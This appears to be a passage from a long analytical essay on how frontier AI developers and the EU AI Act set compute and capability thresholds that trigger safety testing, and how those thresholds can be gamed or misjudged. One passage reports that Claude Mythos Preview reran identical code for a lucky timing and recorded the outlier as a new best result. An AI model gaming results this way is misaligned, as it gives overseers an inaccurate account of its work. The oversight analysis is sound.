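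A developer that wanted to delay the separate analysis would no longer need to choose a favourable baseline or dataset, because it could judge that the improvement was not significant. Under the old rule, an auditor could at least have asked for the calculation behind a reported 3.5 and repeated it with other weights. The new test does let the company consider post-training and anything else it knows about the model, much of which the old metric left out. This will probably help an honest developer make better decisions, but the test will also make it easier for a dishonest developer to defend a bad one.

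GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Risk Reports go further than system cards because they also assess the overall level of risk. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the first report with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR could reach that view because the report contained an argument to assess, which the old rule did not require for a model below the trigger.

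Fixed schedules do not guarantee complete testing either. According to *Parv Mahajan's Shortform*, Anthropic skipped the most labour-intensive tests of biological and chemical risk for Claude Opus 5 because it lacked the time. These tests include uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was probably less dangerous than its Mythos 5 model because Opus 5 was weaker overall, although the two scored similarly on nearly all the automated tests. Mahajan accepts the conclusion but calls the reasoning deeply flawed. If his account is right, Anthropic used a broad comparison of two models to decide how much testing was enough, much as it did under the fourfold rule, but without a numerical threshold.

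Other critics objected to how Anthropic had presented its earlier commitments. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that, in conversations over several years, Anthropic employees had told him at most that the company would revise the policy as it learned more. They had never told him that its promises depended on other companies making similar ones. In the policy itself, Anthropic responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument applies to pausing and expensive safeguards, but much less to a rule that only told the company when to test.

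### OpenAI's twofold and Google DeepMind's sixfold trigger

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks that Anthropic describes as broadly similar to its own. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, called for evaluations as often as necessary to catch any substantial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 was more tentative. The company was "aiming" to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

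In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its sixfold trigger with an intention to regularly evaluate its most powerful models and any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability. Its tests have alert thresholds, scores meant to give warning that a model could reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, dropping the twofold trigger and listing the kinds of release the framework covers, such as every frontier model it plans to offer outside the company and smaller updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable.

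The table shows how long effective compute would take to reach each trigger at 11.8-fold growth a year.

| Company | Trigger | Years in force | Time to reach it | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | more than 2× | December 2023 to April 2025 | 3.4 months | A list of the kinds of model and release to evaluate |
| Anthropic | 4× | September 2023 to February 2026 | 6.7 months | Risk Reports every 3–6 months, and extra analysis of "significantly more capable" models |
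| Google DeepMind | 6× | May 2024 to February 2025 | 8.7 months | Regular evaluation of the most powerful models, with alert thresholds |

A lower trigger brings tests sooner but may not be safer, because the tests may be quicker and less thorough. Anthropic made this objection to its own three-month interval. The three figures are also hard to compare, because each company chose its own way to measure effective compute. If OpenAI's method had given results half as large as Anthropic's, its twofold trigger would have matched Anthropic's fourfold one.

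### GPT-4.5 and the "frontier" label

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, while its twofold trigger was still in force. In one sentence of the model's system card, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", described it as its largest language model yet, and claimed a more than tenfold improvement on GPT-4's computational efficiency. Together these statements look suspicious, because OpenAI appears to be announcing a gain five times the size of its own trigger while placing the model outside the category that its safety policy addressed.

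The testing record does not support that suspicion. OpenAI carried out the evaluations that the twofold trigger required. It reported running automated tests of dangerous capabilities throughout training, on early versions after post-training, and on the version it launched. Its internal Safety Advisory Group then rated the model's overall risk as medium. A company trying to hide a large gain would also be unlikely to publicize it in the document that regulators and critics were most likely to read.

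The two statements use different baselines. The tenfold figure compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4, which was almost two years old, while the claim about the frontier compares it with OpenAI's newer reasoning models. GPT-4.5 scored below o1, o3-mini and the research assistant deep research on most of the tests of dangerous capabilities. METR had access to an earlier version of GPT-4.5 for seven days and also placed its performance between GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, and o1.

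GPT-4.5's effective compute, expressed as a multiple of an earlier model's, depends heavily on the baseline. Interconnects' newsletter article *GPT-4.5* repeats outside estimates that the model took about ten times GPT-4's training compute, perhaps from five times the parameters and twice the data, but warns that no published numbers support this. If the estimate is right, and if OpenAI meant that its training methods were ten times as efficient, then effective compute rose about a hundredfold from GPT-4. But OpenAI did not define "computational efficiency". It may have meant something else, such as the combined effect of scale and better methods, in which case the increase would be about tenfold. The multiple would often be less than one if measured against o1 by performance on the dangerous-capability tests. All of these comparisons would be defensible, provided that the developer named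 the baseline.

Interconnects reports that the updated card linked from OpenAI's launch announcement no longer contained the line about the frontier. The writer had disagreed with that line because GPT-4.5 was the largest model the public had ever been able to try. OpenAI seems to have changed only its description of the model, not its assessment of the risk. The later web version of OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* gives the same ratings as the original, with medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy. OpenAI may have been correcting a clumsy phrase or responding to the attention it attracted, but no public evidence shows which.

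Two months later, in April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because, a spokesperson said, it was not a frontier model. In the framework that OpenAI adopted the same month, "frontier model" became one of the terms that determine what the company must evaluate. A developer's choice of words can therefore partly determine whether a model must be evaluated, as an effective-compute figure used to. The framework's provision for unexpectedly capable updates limits this, and OpenAI does test its major releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for example, reports that the company ran its full set of safety evaluations on that model before release. The label matters more for models that a company presents as modest updates.

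### Evidence of deliberate understatement

No public case shows that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind deliberately understated an increase in effective compute. The closest thing to an accusation was about a different measurement, and the person who made it withdrew it.

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model needed stronger safeguards if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could replicate itself. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus, it treated the same score on five sample tasks as a "yellow line", an early warning below the real threshold. The model did not reach that score. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic first argued that Anthropic had misdescribed its own threshold. He wrote that he would have called it a lie if the employees he spoke to had not seemed genuinely unable to see the problem. Another commenter found that the policy had offered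 the five tasks only as examples, so Anthropic had not clearly changed the rule. He still thought the yellow line was a poor warning, because tasks drawn from the same set as the real test might not give warning before a model reached the threshold. The critic apologised and corrected his public statements.

The episode shows that outsiders can easily mistake ambiguity for dishonesty, even when they have the text of the rule and a published evaluation report. They have much less information about effective compute. Version 2.2 did not require Anthropic to publish the figure, the datasets or the weights, so nobody outside the company could check whether its results tended to fall just under four times.

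Anthropic's behaviour elsewhere gives some reason to trust it. In its report on Claude 3, the company said it expected that it had "substantially under-elicited" the model's capabilities, which it would have been unlikely to volunteer if it wanted the model to look weak. It also put stronger safeguards in place in May 2025, and says it has done so whenever it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. But this evidence comes from the later stage, where staff, the board and outside readers could examine a written report. The effective-compute figure came earlier and far fewer people saw it, so a company could be scrupulous about its reports and still be careless or dishonest about the figure used to decide whether to write one.

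## Anthropic's test for a doubled rate of AI progress, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's 2025 policy used effective compute to set the fourfold testing trigger and also to define a dangerous acceleration in AI progress. If AI systems did enough of the research behind their successors, each generation could arrive faster than the last, perhaps too fast for anyone to assess the risks in time. Anthropic took a doubling of the normal rate of progress as the sign that this was happening. A developer can stay below such a threshold by understating recent progress or overstating the earlier progress used as the baseline. If the rule also depends on what caused the speed-up, the developer can attribute it to something other than AI.

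### A thousandfold increase in a year

In March 2025 Anthropic divided its threshold for AI research into two. A model would reach the lower threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The higher threshold concerned "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic would treat it as crossed if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew, or was projected to grow, as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

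Anthropic estimated the average by multiplying the 11.8-fold yearly growth from training compute and better algorithms (4.2 × 2.8) by 3 for post-training, which gives about 35. The compute and algorithm figures come from published research, while Anthropic calls the post-training figure an informal estimate. Two years at that pace would multiply effective compute by 1,225 (35 × 35), which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

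The threshold is the square of the baseline, so any proportional error in the baseline is squared too. If post-training had contributed a factor of 2 a year, the threshold would have been about 550, and with a factor of 5 it would have been about 3,500. Overestimating past progress therefore makes the threshold harder to reach, even if the company measures the present year perfectly.

The figure for algorithms, which comes from Ho and colleagues, is also open to dispute. Whitfill's tentative correction of their work cuts the gain to about 12% a year, which would lower the mark to about 200. If a developer measured the new year with the same biased method, it would inflate both sides of the comparison, so the errors would partly cancel, but they wouldn't cancel if it switched methods in between.

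Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to have, at minimum, security that could stop states from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic also expected that it would have to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from models that pursue their own goals.

The 2025 definition began by mentioning an ability to cause acceleration, but its specific test compared only amounts of growth, regardless of cause. A doubling in the rate of progress that came entirely from new data centres would have met the test.

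### Three new wordings in under five months

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* dropped the figures of 35 and 1,000, along with effective compute. The threshold now applied once the company determined that a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic called this a working definition.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from 2 April, set a test that lasted five weeks. There were two ways to cross the threshold. The first was for Anthropic's models to be able to replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, which it defined as within a factor of five. The second was for the company to observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the rate it would expect if AI had made no significant contribution to the research. For the second, it also had to be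 plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, was a substantial cause of the doubling.

A footnote gives an example of doubled progress. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubled progress would fit two such years of growth into one, for an 81-fold increase. These numbers are only illustrative, so Anthropic had not lowered its threshold from 1,000-fold to 81-fold.

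Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 as mostly clarification, with some changes of substance to match its original intent. But the new baseline is much harder to check than the old one. The old baseline was the rate of AI progress between 2018 and 2024, which anyone can debate using published models. Anthropic now has to estimate how fast it would have progressed in 2026 without its own tools, which nobody can observe.

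In July, Anthropic added another comparison in version 3.4. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest progress the company has seen over at least three generations of models without significant AI contributions. Suppose progress on some index would run at 10 points a year without AI's help, actually runs at 20, and once ran at 15 for three generations without significant AI contributions. Version 3.1 counts this as a doubling because 20 is twice 10. Under version 3.4, the rate would have to reach 30, which is twice 15.

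| Version | In force from | What has to double | Baseline | Must AI be a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Effective compute growth of the world's most capable model | Average for 2018–2024 | Not in the specific test |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | AI progress | 2018–2024 | Yes, a model must be able to bring it about |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Progress in overall AI capabilities | Expected rate without significant AI contributions | Plausibly, and to a substantial degree |
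| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Progress in overall AI capabilities | That rate and also the fastest extended rate without significant AI contributions | Plausibly, and to a substantial degree |

Anthropic said people had asked whether the threshold would count a case in which overall progress was steady or slowing but would have been far slower without AI. It decided it should not, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend might well stay steady. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

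The explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because a temporary obstacle, such as a chip shortage, could hide a strong AI contribution until the obstacle went away and progress jumped. The added comparison can only make the threshold harder to cross. A smaller edit also makes it harder to cross, by changing the condition from a continued trend that "could" lead to further acceleration in version 3.1 to one that "seems likely to" in version 3.4.

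### How Anthropic measured its own acceleration

Five days after version 3.1 took effect, Anthropic applied it to Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model introduced a capability index and a slope ratio, which is the recent rate of improvement on the index divided by the earlier rate.

The index is an internal version of Epoch AI's, which follows the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Both use item response theory, a technique from educational testing that places the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale. In its common form, the expected score of a model with ability C on a benchmark of difficulty D is

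score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The fit estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, and it can do so even if most models have taken only a few of the benchmarks.

Anthropic used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few models and benchmarks appear in both the internal and public data, so the two sets of scores are only weakly linked. An outsider could apply the method to public scores but would get different numbers.

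The index is least precise for the most capable models, where precision matters most. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, and near-perfect scores give little information about how much better a model is than its predecessor. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and found quite wide error bars for Mythos Preview.

To calculate the slope ratio, Anthropic took the highest-scoring setting of each of its models and kept only the models that beat all earlier ones, which left few points. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this three times, once with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

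The three ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, so some fell below 2, the mark for a doubling, and some above it. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, the next model, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3.

If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its slope means squaring the yearly growth in effective compute, from 9-fold to 81-fold in the illustration. On the same assumption and illustrative 9-fold baseline, a slope ratio of 1.86 corresponds to about 60-fold growth a year, and a ratio of 4.28 to about 12,000-fold. The 12,000-fold figure isn't a believable forecast, because it extrapolates from a single step between two models to a whole year.

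Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks. It kept the mix it regularly tracks, and acknowledged that another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It also removed groups of benchmarks and models to see how the result changed. Anthropic presents these trials in one passage as confirming that the ratio is relatively stable, but says in its conclusion that the size of the bend in the trend varied significantly between them. Both can be true if the trend always bent upwards, but by different amounts. Anthropic didn't publish the individual ratios, so readers can't tell how many fell below 2.

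### What a later release date would have done

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 61 days later. At 67.4 points a year, 61 days of progress comes to about 11.3 points. If the same 11.3 points had arrived d days after Opus 4.6, the slope ratio would have been roughly

ratio = 262 / d

At 61 days this gives 4.3, which matches the published 4.28 apart from rounding. At 131 days it gives 2, so if an otherwise identical model had been announced 70 days later, in mid-June, even the highest of the three ratios would have been about 2.

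This simplified arithmetic assumes that Anthropic dated models by their public announcement and that the fitted line passes through both models' scores. On the published chart, the two scores look closer together, about 8 points apart. An 8-point jump after 61 days gives a ratio of about 3, and a delay of only about a month would reduce the ratio to 2.

The length of the window has a similar effect. The policy defines doubling as two years' progress in one year, so a full year is a natural window. If progress ran at 15.7 points a year until Opus 4.6 and then jumped by 11.3 points, the index rose about 24 points in the year before Mythos Preview's announcement. That is 1.55 times the baseline, or about 1.3 times if the jump was 8 points. So Anthropic had probably not yet observed a doubled year, but it could have expected one if the new pace continued. The threshold also covers progress the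 company expects, but Anthropic said it didn't know whether the pace would continue.

A developer controls its release dates, and Mythos Preview had no general release to date it by. Delaying a strong model by two months only to lower the measured rate of progress would make little commercial sense. A company would more plausibly delay for other reasons and welcome the lower figure.

### Anthropic's four arguments about the cause

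Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up. It regards the slope ratio as a way to rule out an AI-driven acceleration. If progress has sped up, the company must investigate the cause. Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace. Those reasons have to meet a fairly high standard, because under version 3.1 AI only has to be a *plausible* substantial cause of a doubling to meet the test.

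Anthropic's most direct evidence is that people made the breakthroughs. It interviewed the staff involved in the advances it could identify, to confirm that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Those models were from an earlier and weaker generation, so it is believable that they contributed little. But Anthropic concedes that this is the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the research details are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information, but the system card's section on external testing describes how well the model performed on research tasks and gives no reviewer's opinion on who deserves credit for the advances.

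Interviews are also weak evidence here. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity have led it to doubt that people accurately judge AI's effect on their own work. Researchers may also prefer to credit themselves rather than AI.

Under version 3.4, a developer that wrongly credited its staff instead of AI for progress, even once, could make the threshold harder to reach from then on. If AI did not contribute significantly to the progress from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, Anthropic could argue that these three models set a new record for extended progress without AI. That would raise the baseline from about 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and the doubled rate that would meet the threshold from 31 to about 58. Anthropic has not said that it will count the models this way, and they may be too close together to qualify as separate generations.

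Anthropic also argued that the measurement covers only past progress. Whatever sped up the work on Mythos Preview happened before the model was available to help, so the slope can't show how the model will affect work on its successors. That is correct, and it means Mythos Preview didn't cause its own jump. But an earlier Claude model might have, so the argument doesn't show that the company was below the threshold. The index can measure a model's contribution only after the next model exists, which is a weakness because Anthropic wants the threshold to apply early in any feedback loop, before progress becomes extreme.

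To look ahead, Anthropic relied on productivity estimates. It asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold. In its later system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic described the survey as an informal, opt-in poll with 130 responses and warned against treating quick reactions as reliable. Respondents chose from fixed options, and the question gave a 1.25-fold gain as an example, which may have lowered the answers.

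Anthropic argued that a fourfold gain in productivity doesn't double progress, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. It estimated that the overall gain was below twofold, and that reaching twofold would take roughly ten times the observed productivity gain. A simple way to express this is

progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^ε

where ε is the elasticity, a measure of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. If a 40-fold productivity gain is needed to double progress, ε is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3. With ε at 0.4 the factor would be 1.7. With ε at 0.5 it would be exactly 2, and Anthropic would have reached the mark.

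Anthropic published neither its value for the elasticity nor the calculation behind it. The general point about compute is sound, and few people would expect research to speed up fourfold just because researchers write code four times as fast. But the conclusion depends on the elasticity, which is very hard to estimate, and outsiders can't check whether Anthropic chose a sensible value.

Finally, Anthropic pointed to reports from some staff, in the first weeks of internal use, that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. When the company looked into these reports, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

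This is plausible, since early enthusiasm for a new tool often fades. But Anthropic acknowledges that focusing on the positive claims introduced some selection bias. Checking only the large claims can lower the total but never raise it. The system card doesn't list the claims or give their number.

### Staff surveys and METR's review

Anthropic says its daily experience with Mythos Preview was the most significant factor in the decision, ahead of these four arguments. The model didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgment after talking to employees and observing their work. The company's automated research tasks could no longer help, because the model beat the best human results on them.

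The system card gives examples of Mythos Preview's limits. In one, the model reran identical code to get a lucky timing and recorded an outlier as a new best result. A developer might measure its own effective compute selectively in the same way. But in an outside test on an unpublished machine-learning problem, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6, even though a lack of time limited its experiments. The tester estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to do the same.

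Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't hold those discussions this time.

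For the previous model, Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 staff members, and their answers were the main evidence in the automated-research section of its February 2026 Risk Report, which METR reviewed. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have given the most reassuring answer. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%.

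Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged those five directly and reported that each had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that no participant believed the model met the threshold. According to METR, one of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one unclear. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

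METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up was much more likely to lower the result than to raise it. The survey's wording may also have lowered the result. Its title included the safety level in question, and the table with the key question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

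METR also argued that showing a model can't fully replace researchers doesn't show that it can't greatly accelerate them. This criticism applies directly to the doubled-progress threshold, because progress might still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. Anthropic answered in the Mythos Preview system card that a dramatic acceleration would probably require either very broad abilities or extreme specialised ones, and that its staff would notice the extreme specialised ones. That may be right, but the argument again depends on the judgment of people inside the company.

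METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this view largely on evidence outside the Risk Report, including its own tests and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. METR recommended that Anthropic also track earlier signs of acceleration, such as algorithmic efficiency over time.

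Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review. METR said the process was still a pilot and that it hoped in future to limit this right to removing sensitive information. Anthropic removed nothing and allowed METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. The right could still have made METR more cautious, and readers can't tell from the published text whether it did.

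### Candour and discretion

The timing of version 3.1 looks bad. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February when the company rewrote the threshold on 2 April, and Mythos Preview was the first model it would judge by the new wording. The new text also made explicit that the cause of an acceleration matters, and Anthropic's defence relied largely on that point. However, the 2025 text already referred to an ability to *cause* acceleration, and version 3.0 was about what a model could do, so this part of the change can fairly be called a clarification. The rough full-year figures, 1.3 to 1.55 times the baseline, also suggest that Mythos Preview would not clearly have met a test that ignored causes, at least against recent progress.

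The policy didn't require Anthropic to publish a slope ratio, but it published one anyway, with an upper value more than twice the threshold. It also said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. A company trying to understate the result would more likely have reported only the ratio of 1.86, which comes from placing the breakpoint at Opus 4.5. Anthropic also kept Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking abilities, although it says the policy didn't require this.

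The incentive to stay below the threshold was weaker than in 2025. If Anthropic had crossed it, the company would have had to take on ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, and obtain an outside review of its Risk Report. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model, it would have had to delay development until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make that case, it would have had to delay until its own protections were at least as good as theirs. Otherwise the policy left any delay to Anthropic's judgment.

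Still, the argument depends most on the interviews, the elasticity and one senior official's impressions, and outsiders can't properly examine any of them. The official who made the determination also interprets the policy. A less honest company could have published almost the same document even if the facts were very different.

### Findings for later models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after it announced Mythos Preview. It reported that Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the trend through Opus 4.6, within the error bars, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. The trend rose 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of it and Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead.

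This is some evidence that Mythos Preview was an exception and that the pace had not changed permanently. It is little evidence about whether Mythos Preview speeds up research, because nine days was too short for its help to show, even allowing for earlier internal use. The slope ratio left out Opus 4.7 because it scored below Mythos Preview. In a simplified fit that starts both lines on the trend at Opus 4.6, including it would have cut the ratio from about 3.6 to 2.3, so a developer who wanted to report a low figure would have had reason to include it.

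In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 concluded that the model did not cross the threshold. According to the card, the model's research abilities were comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5, but it was not close to replacing the company's researchers and had not dramatically accelerated AI progress.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reached a similar result. Anthropic judged the model well below its human researchers and said the model's ability to speed up internal research was "in line with current trends". METR's tests were consistent with this assessment. But the threshold compares progress with what would have happened without significant help from AI, and by September the current trend may already have included substantial AI help.

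## The European Union's training-compute threshold as a developer's own estimate

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at a fixed number of operations. This is simpler than the quantity Anthropic's policies used, because a developer doesn't have to estimate efficiency or choose an earlier model for comparison. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules. But developers still count the operations themselves, and some of the counting requires judgment.

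*Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer whose model exceeds that threshold must evaluate it, assess and reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

### Which operations count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model). If a developer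 generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100.

The list of exclusions is longer. A developer need not count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- testing that does not improve the model
- research that helps only through what people learn from it
- training a teacher model that the new model imitates
- training reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning
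- repeating calculations to save memory.

The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run as work on the same model. If the developer builds on existing weights, it must also count the compute used to produce them. The developer therefore can't restart the count with each update, as it could under a rule that compared each model only with the one before.

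Developers may use any estimation method that they believe is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, provided they document their assumptions. The European Commission describes two. One uses hardware records:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that speed they achieved. The other method works for many large language models:

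C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in training.

### A model just below the line

By the second formula, a hypothetical model with 180 billion parameters, trained on 7 trillion tokens, would use 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training. If post-training took another 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and generating private synthetic data took 1.2 × 10²⁴, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold.

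Suppose a larger model acted as a teacher for part of the training. The guidelines exclude the compute for training the teacher but don't mention the compute for running it. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a teacher with 450 billion parameters that processes a trillion tokens uses 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including this compute brings the total to 10.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, above the threshold. The compute for running the teacher probably should count, because it contributes to the new model's abilities in much the same way as synthetic data does. A developer could still argue that the exclusion for teachers covers it.

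| What the developer counts | Total, in 10²⁴ FLOP | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, post-training and all private synthetic data | 9.6 | No |
| The same, plus running the teacher | 10.5 | Yes |
| The same, plus running the teacher, after publishing the synthetic data | 9.3 | No |

The last row follows from the exclusion for public data. The developer could remove 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the count by publishing its synthetic dataset, without changing the model. But competitors could then train on the data, so the developer would be giving up a lot to avoid a notification.

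Leaving out discarded samples is harder to defend, because the guidelines address it directly, but it could still bring a model's reported total below the threshold of 10²⁵. Epoch AI reports that generating synthetic data for one model, phi-4, took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, which it calls a relatively extreme case. The invented model's total, without the teacher, would be 10.3 × 10²⁴ at that proportion. If the developer had kept a quarter of the samples and counted only those, it would report 8.9 × 10²⁴.

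The hardware method leaves room for error too. Suppose the pre-training run used 5.3 million chip-hours on H100 chips, for which the guidelines use a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed, the run took 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If they averaged 45%, it took 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to push the total past the threshold. Both percentages could be accurate for the same run, because the higher one might include the repeated calculations that a developer need not count. An auditor would have to know whether the developer's percentage included them.

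The 30% margin is wider than any of these differences. A model reported at 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have taken 12.5 × 10²⁴, and the estimate would still be within the margin. This makes a low estimate hard to challenge, although it doesn't entitle a developer to subtract 30% from its best estimate.

Even so, developers have less room to understate training compute than effective compute. In the earlier worked example, the choice of exponent alone could lower the effective-compute result by a factor of 1.6. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, understating it by a factor of 1.3 delays when a model crosses the threshold by about 2.2 months. The delay also doesn't recur with each new model, because the threshold is fixed while the models grow.

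### Models that another company modifies

If an outside company uses more than a third as much compute as the original training to modify a model, the European Commission normally treats that company as the provider of the modified model, with its own legal obligations. If the company can't find out or estimate the original training compute, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model already classed as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other models.

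Under this rule, the threshold again depends on a baseline, the compute used to train the original model. An outside company could use up to 10²⁵ FLOP to modify a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but only 10²⁴ FLOP to modify one trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission reasons that the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It also acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion.

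The rule seems to leave a gap just above the main threshold. Suppose a company takes a model that another developer trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total, 10.5 × 10²⁴, is above the main threshold, but the modification is only 31% of the original compute, which is below the one-third threshold for modifications. On a literal reading, the company doesn't become the model's provider and the original developer isn't responsible for the extra training, so nobody would have to notify the Commission. The one-third figure is only indicative, though, so the Commission could still decide that the modification had changed the model enough to make the company responsible.

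### Notification and the right to contest

*Article 52* requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers allocate compute in advance, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total before the main training run and monitor it afterwards. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer estimated it.

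A developer may have to notify before training ends if it can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to cross the threshold. The guidelines don't say what probability counts as reasonably likely. The invented model's estimated total is 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the 30% margin represents two standard deviations of a normally distributed error, there is about a 39% chance that the true total exceeds 10²⁵. A cautious developer would notify at that probability, but one that wanted to avoid the obligations could say that its best estimate was below the threshold.

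A developer that concludes its model is below the threshold does not notify the Commission, so the Commission may never see the estimates that most need checking. The Commission can ask for the documented assumptions, but it first has to suspect that the model is close to the threshold.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold can still argue in its notification that, exceptionally, the model does not pose systemic risks, mainly by showing that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The European Commission accepts both benchmark results and forecasts from scaling analyses as evidence. The developer therefore has some of the same discretion here as in measuring effective compute, and it has an incentive to choose forecasts that make the model look weak.

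The procedure limits what a developer can gain this way. The developer bears the burden of proof, its obligations continue while the Commission considers the case, and safeguards it has added or planned are not grounds for an exemption. If the Commission accepts the argument, it can later reverse its decision if relevant facts change or it learns that the information was misleading.

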